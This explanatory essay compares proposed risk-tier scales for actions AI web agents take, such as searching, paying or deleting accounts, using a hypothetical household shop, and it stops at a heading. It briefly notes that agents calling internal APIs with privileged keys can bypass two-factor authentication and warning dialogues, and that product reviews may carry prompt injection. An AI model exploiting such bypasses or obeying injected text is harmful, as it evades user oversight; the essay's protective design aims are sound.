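# Risk tiers for the actions AI agents take on websites

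## Web agents, side effects and what can be undone

A risk tier rates the harm an action on a website could do when an AI agent takes it on a person's behalf. Searching a shop's catalogue belongs in the lowest tier, while paying for an order or deleting an account belongs near the top. Software can use these tiers to let harmless actions run unattended and to stop before dangerous ones to ask the user or require them to prove their identity again.

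A web agent is a program built around a language model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there. For a web agent, that environment consists of websites. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for all white shoes in size 10 to be added to a wishlist. The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation of the site's current state, and the model picks an action based on the request, the observation and the steps so far. The agent runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the action, and the site returns a new state to observe.

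The Knight Institute essay separates agency from autonomy, and a risk tier can restrict either. Agency depends on what the agent's tools let it do. Autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user's involvement. A program that can call only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. A developer can reduce a shopping agent's agency by withholding the payment function, or leave its agency unchanged and reduce its autonomy by requiring the user's approval before it pays.

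### Operating pages and calling operations

Most websites offer an agent only the pages they made for people. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's site for web developers, lists the ways an agent can read such a page. It can send a screenshot to a vision model, which identifies buttons and fields by their appearance and position. It can read the page's HTML, which shows how elements are nested. It can also read the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers and similar aids, and which reduces the page to the role, name and state of each interactive element. Current agents combine these methods, then click, type and open addresses much as a person would.

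Agents can work from a screenshot or a page's code, but both have drawbacks. A screenshot omits the contents of collapsed menus. The full page code can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for), and Lù and colleagues put the cost of one 20-step task on such pages at roughly $40 with a 2025 model. The larger problem for risk is that the agent has to guess what a button does. Kulikowski and More expect an agent to treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link, but that helps only if designers make dangerous buttons big. They also describe buttons that developers build from generic page elements and scripts. The code does not mark these elements as buttons, and a screenshot shows where they are but not what they will trigger.

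An agent can instead call an operation by name and pass it values, for instance "add to cart" with a product number and a quantity. Many sites already have web APIs, which are sets of such operations for other programs to call. Lù and colleagues point out that these usually cover far fewer actions than the pages do, so agents that use them often have to fall back on clicking. They also warn that the APIs behind a site's own pages are designed for browsers, and that an agent calling them directly with a privileged key can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication. Direct calls also skip any warning dialogue that exists only in the page.

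They propose an interface built for agents from the start, which might let agents do more than the existing API allows but less than a human visitor may do. They deliberately offer principles for it rather than a prototype. WebMCP, a proposed web standard that developers can try in Chrome, is a partial step in this direction. It lets a page define tools for agents, and Kulikowski and More note that a tool for a sensitive action, such as a purchase, can request confirmation from the user. "Agent-facing interface" is the general term for a machine-readable description of what a site lets agents do, published alongside its pages for people.

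### A shop with eight operations

An operation is one thing that a site lets an agent do. Imagine an online shop for household goods that offers eight of them.

| Operation | What it changes | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Search products | Nothing that lasts | Nothing |
| Read order history | Nothing on the site, though the agent now holds personal data | Nothing, unless the data travels further |
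| Add to cart | The contents of the cart | Removing the item |
| Change delivery address | Where future parcels go | Entering the old address again before a parcel leaves |
| Post a review | A public page | Deleting the review, which people may already have read |
| Place and pay for an order | Money, stock and, soon, a parcel in transit | Cancelling in time, or a return and a refund |
| Cancel an order | The order and its place in the queue | Ordering again, if the item and the price are still there |
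| Delete the account | Login, history and saved details | Usually nothing the user can do |

A side effect is any change an operation makes beyond returning a response. An operation is read-only if it returns information and changes nothing that the user or the site cares about, as with the product search. It is state-changing if it alters something that persists, as adding to the cart does. A read-only operation can still lead to harm that can't be undone. For example, the order history may reveal a medical condition or a home address, and once the agent has passed that information to a stranger, no later step can take it back.

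It isn't always obvious which actions on a web page have lasting effects. *WebOperator* (2025), a system that lets agents explore several courses of action on a site, separates temporary state from persistent state. Scrolling, opening a dropdown and ticking a box affect only the current page. Server-side changes, submitted forms, cookies and browser storage persist, and the system treats actions that affect them as destructive. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human-labelled actions on real websites, makes a similar distinction within a single task. It treats typing a review as trivial in effect but posting it as one of the most serious cases. Submission is therefore a good rule of thumb but a crude one, since WebOperator's rule, read literally, puts a submitted search form in the same group as a submitted order.

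*ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday online errands on live websites. For each task, human annotators identified the final request that would cause an irreversible side effect, and the test software blocks that request before it reaches the server. The benchmark leaves out tasks that cannot be controlled by blocking a single request. Even in the tasks it keeps, earlier steps can have side effects. For example, an agent on a shopping site may fill the cart and change the delivery address before it reaches payment.

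### What it takes to undo something

An operation is reversible if the user can return things to the way they were. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose instructions change while they work, gives this a compact form. An action $a$ is reversible if there is an inverse action $a^{-1}$ such that

$$\operatorname{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \operatorname{exec}(a) \equiv \operatorname{id},$$

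which means that carrying out $a$ and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing. Removing an item is the inverse of adding it to the cart. The paper applies the test to the state of the world only. An agent's own memory poses no such problem, since the runtime can always cut it back to an earlier point.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or program acting must already have the power to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. For example, when an agent changes a delivery address, the first requirement fails if nobody kept a copy of the old one. The second fails if the shop lets only its support staff change an address while an order is open. The third fails once the warehouse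 has printed the label, because an outsider has then acted on the new address. A public review fails the third requirement almost at once, because its readers still know what it said after it is deleted.

Restoring the old state can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on files that someone else had edited after the agent, and restoring the saved copy erased the later, legitimate edits. The same could happen at the shop if a user notices the wrong address and corrects it by phone, and a rollback then restores the address from before either change.

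Many operations fall between full restoration and no remedy. A refund for a paid order gives back the money, but the user has waited, perhaps paid for return postage, and missed the birthday the present was for. The usual word for this is compensation: a further action makes up for the effect without erasing it. Authors disagree on which side of the line such cases belong:

- *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts a side effect as irreversible when the agent runtime cannot restore the earlier state alone. Its examples include sending an email and deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control.
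- *Revisable by Design* reserves the word for actions with no compensation at all, or with compensation at a prohibitive cost.
- *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a separate class for compensatable actions, yet lists completed financial settlements as irreversible, along with the deletion of account archives.

Under the strict rule, the paid order is irreversible as soon as the agent submits it, but under the rule that considers cost, it may be reversible if the shop refunds promptly. For a shop, the workable definition is that an operation is irreversible if the user cannot undo its effect, or can do so only at a large cost. Deleting the account qualifies. Whether paying for an order qualifies depends on the shop's terms and how much time has passed, which cannot be determined from the button. For example, a shop might let the user cancel free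 of charge only within the first hour.

Reversibility is also only one part of risk. Waghmare and Sufi warn against using it in place of severity, because a reversible action may do serious harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a changed address takes seconds to correct but can send an expensive parcel to a stranger in the meantime. An action can also be harmless but strictly irreversible, such as posting a one-word review that nobody minds.

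### The grading that HTTP already has

The web has had a coarse version of this grading since its early years. Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, and every HTTP request carries a method, such as GET or POST, that indicates its purpose. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, edited by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) contains the current definitions.

In HTTP, a method is safe if it is defined as essentially read-only, meaning that the client (the browser or other program that sends the request) neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. The definition concerns only what the client requested, so a server may still log each visit. Following an advertisement may also cost the advertiser money, but the client is not accountable for that.

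A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect on the server as sending it once. All the safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT (which replaces something with a new version) and DELETE, but POST is not.

Because GET is safe, a search engine's crawler can follow every link on a site, and a browser can load pages in advance, with no expected harm. Under RFC 9110, client programs should also distinguish safe from unsafe methods when they present possible actions, so that the user can learn of an unsafe one before the program requests it. The older HTTP/1.0 specification, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, already reminded programmers that their software represents the user and should make the user aware of actions with unexpected significance.

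Idempotence matters when the connection drops before a response arrives. The client may automatically repeat an idempotent request, but it should not repeat any other request unless it has some way to know that repeating it is harmless or that the original never took effect. If the agent in the shop sends the order by POST and receives no response, the order may or may not exist, and a second attempt may buy a second lamp.

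So idempotence tells us only whether repeating an action is dangerous. Deleting the account is the most drastic operation the shop has, yet it is idempotent because a second deletion finds nothing left to delete. The term can be confusing because *Revisable by Design* uses "idempotent" for actions that leave the world unchanged, but its condition, $\operatorname{exec}(a) \circ \operatorname{exec}(a) \equiv \operatorname{exec}(a)$, also holds for account deletion.

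### Why the method is too little for an agent

HTTP's labels can make an operation look more or less dangerous than it is. A harmless search with many filters, for example, may be too long for a web address, so developers often send it by POST. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) observe in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that an outsider then cannot recognise it as a safe query without specific knowledge of that server. An agent that asks the user's permission before every POST would also ask before these searches, and a user who has approved forty of them will probably not read the next prompt closely.

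Their remedy is a new method, QUERY, which carries its input in the body of the request, as POST does, and is safe and idempotent by definition. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. InfoQ (2026) expects adoption to take years, because clients, servers, proxies and caches all have to support a method before anyone can depend on it. Holtman, in *The Safe Response Header Field*, had earlier defined a header that let a server mark a request, including a POST, as safe to repeat, but the specification has had Historic status since 2021. Because the header came with the server's response, it could help a client decide whether to retry a request but not whether to send it the first time.

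The opposite error, attaching a destructive action to a GET request, is worse, and nothing in the protocol prevents it. RFC 9110 gives the example of content-editing software that uses addresses ending in "page?do=delete". Under the RFC, the site's owner must disable such actions for safe methods. If the owner doesn't, any program that follows links for routine maintenance will delete things, and so will a web agent that is only looking around. It is reasonable to put this duty on the site because the client can't tell whether a site follows the rule.

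Even on a site that follows every rule, POST covers too wide a range of actions to show how risky a request is. RFC 9110 lists among its uses submitting a form, posting a message to a bulletin board, creating a new resource and adding data to an existing one. A newsletter sign-up and a wire transfer can both use POST. In the shop, adding to the cart, posting the review and paying can all use it too, and no standard HTTP method distinguishes paying from adding to the cart. The method also doesn't reflect the values inside the request, so an order for one lamp can use the same method as an order for four hundred.

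When an agent clicks on a page, the page's code determines which request is sent and which HTTP method it uses. The method appears only in the network traffic, where the runtime could intercept the request. ClawBench intercepts requests this way but still relies on people to identify the one that matters.

The shop's developers know the missing facts, such as which orders a customer can cancel and until when, and whether a deleted account leaves a backup. But the user bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, and the shop earns money on orders that go through, so the shop's description of its own payment button may not be the one to trust. This leaves open who should rate the risk of an operation, on what scale, and how the rating should affect the agent that calls the operation and the server that runs it.

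## The risk tiers that have been proposed

Two proposals from 2026 would have websites grade the risk of their own operations for agents. Both use the levels low, medium, high and critical but define them differently, so a purchase rated high on one site may be rated critical on another. Researchers have built other scales for software that judges an agent's actions from outside, and Mastercard and a group of financial specialists have published gradings for their own fields.

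### Two scales for websites

Muñoz Gamarra (2026), in *The Agent-Native Web*, proposes a protocol called AICP, under which a site publishes a manifest of the operations it opens to agents. The site gives each operation one of four tiers:

- Low covers operations that are read-only or informational, such as searching products.
- Medium covers reversible or preparatory ones, such as holding a booking.
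- High covers those with a financial, legal or operational effect, such as buying a ticket.
- Critical covers anything destructive, sensitive or hard to reverse, such as cancelling an account.

In his sample manifests, listing a user's orders is low risk and cancelling an order is critical. Setting up a price watch is also low risk, although strictly speaking it changes state, because the watch presumably keeps running on the site after the agent has left.

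AICP has a separate scale for data sensitivity, because an operation can expose private information without changing anything. Muñoz Gamarra's example is downloading a medical record. He rates the operation as low risk but its data as highly sensitive, and the site requires the user's confirmation. The risk tier alone would not explain why confirmation is needed. The two scales overlap, however, because the definition of the top risk tier, critical, includes the word "sensitive", so a cautious site could place the download in that tier.

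*AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) uses the same four tier names but defines them differently. Low-risk operations are public as well as read-only. Medium-risk operations submit data or start a workflow, and high-risk operations modify the state of the user or the business. The critical tier covers payments, orders, legal commitments, destructive actions and anything irreversible. The draft defines each tier in one sentence and gives no examples for the lower three, so each site has to interpret phrases like "user state" for itself.

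Neither scale is a standard. Muñoz Gamarra self-published version 0.1 of AICP on 9 May 2026. His licence forbids others to modify the text or use it commercially without his written permission, which is awkward because many companies would have to adapt the proposal. AgentManifest is an Internet-Draft, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It carries a notice that the IETF has not approved it, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

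Neither proposal appears to have had a second version by early October 2026, and both authors describe adoption as still to come. Muñoz Gamarra wants web frameworks to generate the manifests, because he expects most sites to ignore a standard that takes a large engineering project to implement. Jernalczyk asks implementers to test the draft and report problems.

### Scales from researchers and industry

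Zheng and colleagues defined three tiers for WebGuard that trained annotators could apply to buttons on real websites. SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as using the search bar. LOW actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out, changing the language or adding an item to a cart. HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples include posting a public review, sending an email, deleting an account and scheduling a test drive. A test drive is free and easy to cancel, so it presumably ranks HIGH because a dealer sets time aside for it.

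Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, grades calls to calendar, email, file and search tools from R0 to R3:

- R0 calls only read, as when an agent searches a calendar.
- R1 calls make a reversible change with little impact, such as saving a draft email.
- R2 calls make a change that outsiders can see or that affects money or privacy, such as sending an email to someone outside.
- R3 calls are destructive or difficult to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

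A call's tier depends on how hard its effect is to reverse and how far it spreads. Younesi grades the whole call, including the values the agent passes, so calls to the same tool can have different tiers. Reading one record may be R0, while exporting everything ranks higher. He describes the tiers as research annotations and does not claim they are a security standard.

*WebOperator* distinguishes temporary from persistent state. It has four labels for actions, but only two of them, safe and destructive, concern risk. The other two are for actions that end the search and actions that would raise an error.

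Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants' developers, suggests permissions that a shopper could grant to an agent and gives each a risk level. Browsing the catalogue and changing the basket are low risk, viewing past orders or saved addresses is medium risk, and completing a purchase or starting a return is high risk. The guide has no critical level and suggests no permission for deleting an account.

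The longest list comes from banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent can do into twelve classes. The lowest six are reading, analysing, drafting for a person, recommending, writing internal records and committing internal changes. The highest six are communicating with outsiders (A7), making bounded transactions such as blocking a card (A8), moving funds (A9), making regulatory filings (A10), changing permissions or infrastructure (A11) and creating or empowering other agents (A12). The paper is a September 2026 working draft circulating for comment.

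Hsu and colleagues say they organise their classes by reversibility, but the order doesn't follow it strictly. They rate outside communication as hard to reverse, yet place it below bounded transactions, which they rate as partially reversible. The top class ranks highest because it amplifies the agent's own power. They put a trade in A8 if someone can still cancel it, and an executed payment in A9. The shop with eight operations could use this distinction to keep an order in the lower class for the hour in which the customer can cancel it free of charge.

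These scales all grade single actions or permissions. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, guidance for people who deploy AI at the university, instead rates a whole AI system as low, moderate or high risk. The ability to perform irreversible actions is one criterion for a high rating. The rating helps an institution decide which systems to review every year, but a runtime can't use it to determine when to stop. A shopping agent rated high-risk would have the same rating while searching for lamps as while paying for one.

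### The shop on five scales

The table places the shop's operations on the scales that best fit a shop. A dagger marks a placement derived from the scale's definitions. Placements without a dagger come from the source, which grades either the same operation or a close match, such as buying a ticket.

| Operation | AICP, Muñoz Gamarra | AgentManifest, Jernalczyk | WebGuard, Zheng and colleagues | Mastercard | R0–R3, Younesi |
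|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search products | low | low† | SAFE | low | R0† |
| Read order history | low | no tier fits† | SAFE† | medium | R0† |
| Add to cart | medium† | medium or high† | LOW | low | R1† |
| Change delivery address | medium or high† | high† | LOW or HIGH† | not listed | R1 or R2† |
| Post a review | medium to critical† | medium or high† | HIGH | not listed | R2† |
| Place and pay for an order | high | critical | HIGH† | high | R2† |
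| Cancel an order | critical | high or critical† | HIGH† | not listed | R2 or R3† |
| Delete the account | critical | critical† | HIGH | not listed | R3† |

Every scale puts the product search in its lowest tier, and every scale that covers account deletion puts it in the highest. The scales disagree mostly about the rows in between, which list actions that take up much of an agent's time when it shops.

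Payment is the most consequential case. Muñoz Gamarra's AICP keeps its top tier for destructive, sensitive or hard-to-reverse operations, whereas Jernalczyk's AgentManifest also puts money and legal commitments there. A runtime that required step-up authentication (a fresh proof of identity) for every critical operation would require it for a five-euro order at a shop that uses AgentManifest, but might allow a purchase of any size with an ordinary confirmation at a shop that uses AICP.

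AICP also ranks cancelling an order above placing one, which is hard to defend for an ordinary shop. In the household shop, users often cancel to correct a mistaken purchase, and if cancelling requires a stricter check than buying, the purchase is harder to undo than it was to make. The ranking makes more sense for travel, the field of most of Muñoz Gamarra's examples, because a cancelled seat may be gone or cost twice as much an hour later.

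Zheng and colleagues and Mastercard both rate adding an item to a shopping cart as low risk. AgentManifest's definitions are loose enough to make it either medium, because it submits data, or high, because it changes something the site stores for the user. The draft requires explicit confirmation for high operations, so on the stricter reading the agent would have to ask before adding each item. Jernalczyk probably doesn't intend this, but the definitions allow it.

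Reading the order history doesn't fit any of AgentManifest's tiers. The history isn't public, so reading it can't be low risk, but reading it also doesn't start a workflow or modify anything, so it doesn't fit the higher tiers. Mastercard rates it medium because its levels combine privacy with the risk of acting. Muñoz Gamarra can rate it low because AICP records sensitivity separately.

### What the boundaries rest on

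Most of these differences come from four tests, which the authors combine in different ways.

The proposed scales usually separate the lowest tier from the next by whether an action changes state. This test divides low from medium in AICP, R0 from R1 in Younesi's tiers, and safe from destructive in WebOperator. It is relatively easy to apply, but it groups adding an item to a basket with making a bank transfer, so a scale with more than two tiers also needs other tests.

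Reversibility separates medium from critical in AICP and R1 from R3. It also helps separate LOW from HIGH in WebGuard. A reversible operation can become irreversible over time, as happens when the free cancellation hour ends.

AICP and Mastercard's list classify operations that involve money as high, AgentManifest classifies them as critical, and Younesi's tiers place them in R2. None of these definitions includes an amount, so a site that wants to treat buying a lamp differently from buying a kitchen has to set its own threshold.

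WebGuard and R2 both explicitly count effects on other people. A LOW action in WebGuard can affect only the user, and R2 includes changes that outsiders can see. Neither website proposal mentions such effects, which is why the public review is so hard to place in AICP. The user can delete the review, which suggests medium, but can't undo its effect on people who have already read it, which suggests critical.

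Anyone who ranks actions on a single scale must decide which test takes priority when two conflict. *The Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, largely avoids this decision by listing several properties separately. An operation is classed as reversible, hard to reverse or irreversible. The most sensitive data it exposes or alters is classed as none, internal, personal or regulated, and its cost as none, low, material or high. The draft also has a field for an overall risk label, but the label is only advisory. Schrock warns against reading the label as a measurement of safety and relies on the server to refuse any request that arrives without proof of authorisation.

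Separate properties keep information that a single tier loses. Schrock points out that an operation can cost little and still be irreversible. But those three lists alone allow 48 combinations, and someone still has to decide which ones should make an agent stop. A site could publish the properties and let each runtime decide, but two agents might then treat the same operation differently.

### A tier for no risk

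The lowest tier in both website proposals is "low". *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) adds a tier below it, "none". AgentTrust is a program that checks an agent's commands, file operations and network requests just before they run, and grades each one "none", "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". It assigns these levels itself, without any declaration from a website.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a comparable grade in its rubric for scoring what an agent has already done. A run gets the best score, 3, if its tool calls had almost no chance of leading to a risky outcome. If the agent made risky calls without asking the user, the score depends on how likely and how severe the outcome was. A likely mild outcome and a possible severe outcome both score 1.

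The value of adding a "none" tier depends on how much the "low" tier already covers. WebGuard's SAFE and Younesi's R0 are close to no-risk tiers. Because WebGuard has SAFE below LOW, its LOW begins roughly where AICP's medium does. AgentManifest would gain little from a "none" tier, since its low tier already contains only public, read-only operations.

AICP would gain more from a tier below low. Its low tier currently groups product searches with order histories, medical records and price watches. With the extra tier, a site could let agents search without logging in, while anything in the low tier would require the user's login and be logged.

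The word "none" could also mislead. Muñoz Gamarra lists prompt injection among the threats to agents, meaning text on a website meant to manipulate them. A product search can return descriptions and reviews by strangers, and one of them may contain such text. A "none" tier can therefore mean only that the search itself changes nothing and reveals nothing private, not that the agent can safely follow instructions in the results.

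### How many tiers are useful

A risk tier is useful only if actions in it are handled differently from actions in other tiers. WebOperator's two tiers, safe and destructive, meet this standard. The system looks for a route through a site by trying actions and backing out of those that lead nowhere. After a safe action, it can return to an earlier page state and try something else. After a destructive action, it marks all earlier states as invalid and starts a new search from the current page. It also delays destructive actions until they seem justified and keeps only the most promising one in its queue.

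WebGuard's three tiers are also useful because they let the user choose whether the agent pauses for LOW actions or only for HIGH ones. Each user sees only two outcomes, pausing and carrying on, but the middle tier lets different users choose different thresholds. Most people won't want to hear about every change to the basket, but someone who shares an account with a parent may.

The line between high and critical in AgentManifest is harder to justify. Jernalczyk requires explicit confirmation and an audit record for both. A critical operation must also declare how the user consents, which can be through explicit consent, step-up authentication or human review. Because explicit consent is enough, a site could treat both tiers almost the same and still follow the draft. The draft also mentions protection against duplicate transactions for critical operations, but this doesn't set them apart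 from high ones, because the requirement that servers enforce it isn't limited to one tier.

AICP has a similar problem. Muñoz Gamarra's samples require the user's confirmation for holding a booking (medium), buying it (high) and cancelling an order (critical). Cancelling an account is also critical, but it requires strong authentication as well as confirmation. Judging by these samples, the tier adds little, because a runtime must check the other fields to determine whether a critical action requires the user to prove their identity again.

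Two experiments give some evidence on whether finer grades help, though neither involved a shop. Younesi's system uses R0–R3 to help decide whether a small model may act alone or should hand a step to a larger one, with a stricter threshold from R2 upwards. He compared versions with and without the risk information, each handing over 30.8% of steps. Both completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks. The version with risk information carried out wrong actions at R2 or above in 3.8% of cases, against 5.8% without it. That is a difference of one step, so the test is too small to show whether the tiers help.

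Yang's results for AgentTrust are more suggestive. The program has five risk levels and four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or send for review. On 300 test scenarios, it reached the right verdict 95.0% of the time but chose the right risk level only 73.7% of the time. So in at least a fifth of the scenarios, it reached the right verdict despite choosing the wrong level. Yang built both the program and the scenarios, which concern developers' tools, so the exact figures may not apply to websites. Still, the results suggest that extra levels give a classifier more chances to be wrong without much effect on what the agent does.

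The twelve classes proposed by Hsu and colleagues can work for banks because an institution lists which classes an agent may use and which it may not, rather than treating them as twelve steps of increasing caution. A long list helps, since a bank may want an agent to block cards but never to release a wire transfer. At the other extreme, Stanford gives its staff a single list of actions that need human approval, including spending, deletions, publishing and changes to permissions. This creates two tiers, which might be enough for many small sites.

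The shop has reason to use more than two tiers. It can let anyone's agent search the catalogue. Reading the order history requires the user's login, but the agent doesn't need to ask first. The agent can also add an item to the cart without asking, as long as it tells the user afterwards, because the item is easy to remove. Changing the address, posting a review, and paying for or cancelling an order require the user's approval beforehand. Deleting the account requires both approval and fresh proof of identity. These five treatments are enough to fill a scale from none to critical. A sixth tier for operations that agents may never perform would be unnecessary, since the shop can leave those operations out of its agent-facing interface and have its server refuse them.

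## How an operation is given its tier

The shop's developer has to assign each operation one of five treatments, from open access for a product search to fresh proof of identity for deleting the account. Some operations fit more than one tier under the short definitions in the two website proposals. A developer can place most of these by asking the questions the existing scales are based on in a fixed order, and letting each answer raise the tier but never lower it.

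### Five questions

1. Does anything persist after the call? If nothing does, the tier is none, or low if the operation returns information about the user. If something does, the tier starts at medium.
2. Can the user undo it alone, for how long and at what cost? The tier stays at medium if the user can undo the effect without help, at no real cost, for as long as they are likely to need. Otherwise it is at least high.
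3. Does it reach other people? If someone else will see the change, receive something or act on it, the tier is at least high.
4. Does it move money or create a legal duty? If so, the tier is at least high.
5. How large can the effect be? If the worst plausible outcome would do the user serious harm that is hard to reverse, the tier is critical.

If $t_1$ to $t_5$ are the tiers that the answers give, the operation gets the highest of them:

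$$t = \max(t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4, t_5).$$

Averaging the answers would put an operation in too low a tier when one answer is severe and the other four are harmless. For example, deleting an account moves no money and affects nobody else, but it belongs in the top tier because the user permanently loses everything in the account.

Adding an item to the cart starts at medium because the change persists. It stays at medium because the user can remove the item at any time for free, nobody else is affected, and no money moves until checkout, whatever the quantity. The tier might be different on a concert venue's site, where a seat in one person's cart may be unavailable to everyone else.

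Posting a review also has a lasting effect. The user can delete the review for free and without anyone's help, which would put the operation in the medium tier, but strangers may read it first, which raises it to high. A review rarely creates a legal duty, although a false accusation could lead to a lawsuit. For a household shop, the worst likely outcome is embarrassment, so the operation doesn't reach the critical tier.

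Placing an order is in the high tier because free cancellation lasts only an hour, warehouse staff act on the order, and placing it spends money. The developer can't judge the order's size without knowing what is in it, since one lamp might cost $40 and four hundred would cost $16,000.

If the developer can't answer a question, it is safer to assume the worse answer. Muñoz Gamarra applies the same principle to whole operations in AICP, where an agent should treat any operation without a risk level as high risk. Zheng and colleagues did the opposite in WebGuard and counted every element that annotators left unlabelled as SAFE. They could do this because the annotators had already searched each page for state-changing actions.

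Some evidence suggests that users care about the same things. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. The task meant to have the highest stakes scored much like the low-stakes ones, but students withdrew trust and wanted to confirm when an action seemed irreversible and visible to outsiders. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which property mattered most. Still, the result is a reason to ask whether an action can be undone and whether it involves other people, separately from how much is at stake.

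### Fixed and computed tiers

The order shows that one operation can deserve different tiers depending on its arguments, the values the agent passes with the call, so Younesi grades whole calls. He used a deterministic set of rules, which he fixed before testing so that he couldn't adjust the tiers to improve his results. The rules distinguish, for example, a bulk deletion with a filter from one without.

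If each operation has one fixed tier, the site can publish the tiers in advance, a user can review the whole list, and the agent knows the tier before it has filled in any values. Sometimes a fixed tier is the only option. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses which tools an agent sees for a task, scoring each tool by its relevance to the request minus a penalty for its risk. This happens before the agent has made any call, so they labelled 6,108 tools from names and descriptions alone and left dangers that depend on the arguments to later safeguards.

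The drawback of a fixed tier is that it must be set for either the operation's worst case or its typical one. Suppose an online shop has a single "delete saved addresses" operation that can remove one address or all of them. A tier set for the worst case makes the agent treat removing one old address as a serious matter, while one set for the typical case lets it delete them all with the same light check.

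A computed tier avoids this, but the call's arguments may not be enough to compute it. A call to place an order might contain only the cart's number, so the server has to look up the total. When a call selects records with a filter, only the server can count how many match. Younesi gives bulk deletion of emails by filter as an example of R3, presumably because a filter can match nearly everything.

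Developers can often avoid the computation by redesigning the operation. For example, they can split deletion into "delete one address" and "delete all addresses", each with its own fixed tier. Splitting works well for differences of kind, such as one versus many or private versus public. For amounts, the shop can set a maximum. If its agent-facing interface rejects orders above $500, placing an order can stay in the high tier.

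Where neither is possible, the site should publish the highest tier that the permitted arguments can reach and state the conditions for a lower one. An agent that ignores those conditions will ask the user too often. If the site instead publishes the typical tier and the conditions for a higher one, an agent that ignores them will place the $16,000 order after only the check required for buying a lamp.

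### Reads that expose private data

The question about persistence gives a read a low tier however private the result is, which is why AICP has a second label, for data sensitivity. Muñoz Gamarra gives it five values:

| Label | What it covers | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anything that anyone may see | A product catalogue |
| Personal | Data that identifies someone | A name or a list of past bookings |
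| Confidential | Private records of a business or an account | A contract or an invoice |
| Special category | The most sensitive facts about a person | Religion, health or biometrics |
| Regulated | Data that a sector's own rules govern | Insurance, healthcare or banking |

In his medical-record example, the label is "special category." Besides the user's confirmation, the agent needs the user's login and a permission for reading medical records. The entry also gives the purpose as showing the record to the user, requires explicit consent, and lets the agent keep the data only for the session.

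The second label also covers data the agent sends. In another sample, a flight search needs an origin, a destination and a departure window, and the site forbids the agent from including a passport number or payment details.

For the household shop, reading the order history would have the low tier and the personal label, and a login would be enough. An online pharmacy could give this operation the same tier, but its order history reveals customers' illnesses, so it should use the special category label and require confirmation.

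The labels don't form a clear scale, however. Health data appears under special category and healthcare data under regulated, so two hospitals could reasonably label the same data differently. A runtime set to pause above a certain level of sensitivity would first need a rule for which of the two ranks higher.

Hsu and colleagues use a similar arrangement for banks. Their scale of action classes ranks an unsupervised, read-only agent below an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They treat the sensitivity of the data an agent can access as a separate modifier, which they say can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

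Li and colleagues instead put both kinds of risk on one scale, whose middle level covers access to sensitive data and writing something that persists. When a human expert checked their labels, the large disagreements were mostly about tools whose descriptions didn't make clear what personal, financial or health data they could access, and the expert chose the more cautious level. The vague descriptions may have contributed to these disagreements as much as the combined scale did, but a second label at least requires the developer to state what the data is.

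Neither label covers what happens to the data afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure in their top class, R4, together with irreparable destruction, and their policy forbids an agent to perform R4 actions on its own. If an agent reads the order history and then emails it to a stranger, sending the email is the disclosure, so that operation needs the high tier.

### Undo windows that close

The question about undoing includes how long an effect can be undone, because many effects are reversible only for a while. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences of actions in mobile apps. They started with three kinds of reversibility: instant, in several steps, and impossible without outside help. After four workshops with twelve experts, they added two more. Some effects can be undone only before a deadline, as when a sender has two minutes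 to retract a message. For others, reversibility depends on the stage of a process. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to send it back afterwards.

They also record separately what remains after an operation is undone. Cancelling an order may trigger a confirmation email, and a reverted edit in a shared document may remain visible in its history.

A window for undoing an action helps only if the user notices the mistake before it closes. Suppose the agent orders the wrong lamp at two in the morning, while the user is asleep, and free cancellation ends at three. The order is reversible for an hour, but the user isn't awake to cancel it. So a developer should count an effect as reversible only if the window is longer than the time a user normally takes to notice. An hour is probably enough when the user watches the agent work, and too short when the agent works overnight.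 If the window lasts until the parcel ships, nobody knows its length in advance, so the safe assumption is the shortest time in which the warehouse might send it.

The window can also depend on what is in the order. The shop can resell an ordinary lamp, but not a blind that its workshop has already cut to measure. If the shop publishes a single tier for all orders, it has to set that tier for the blind. In AICP, a server's response can list the operations available next, each with its values filled in and its own risk level. For example, a flight search can return an offer to hold one particular fare at medium risk. The shop could use the same feature to give "place this order" a tier that fits the cart, and to update it as the order moves through the warehouse.

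### Small orders that add up

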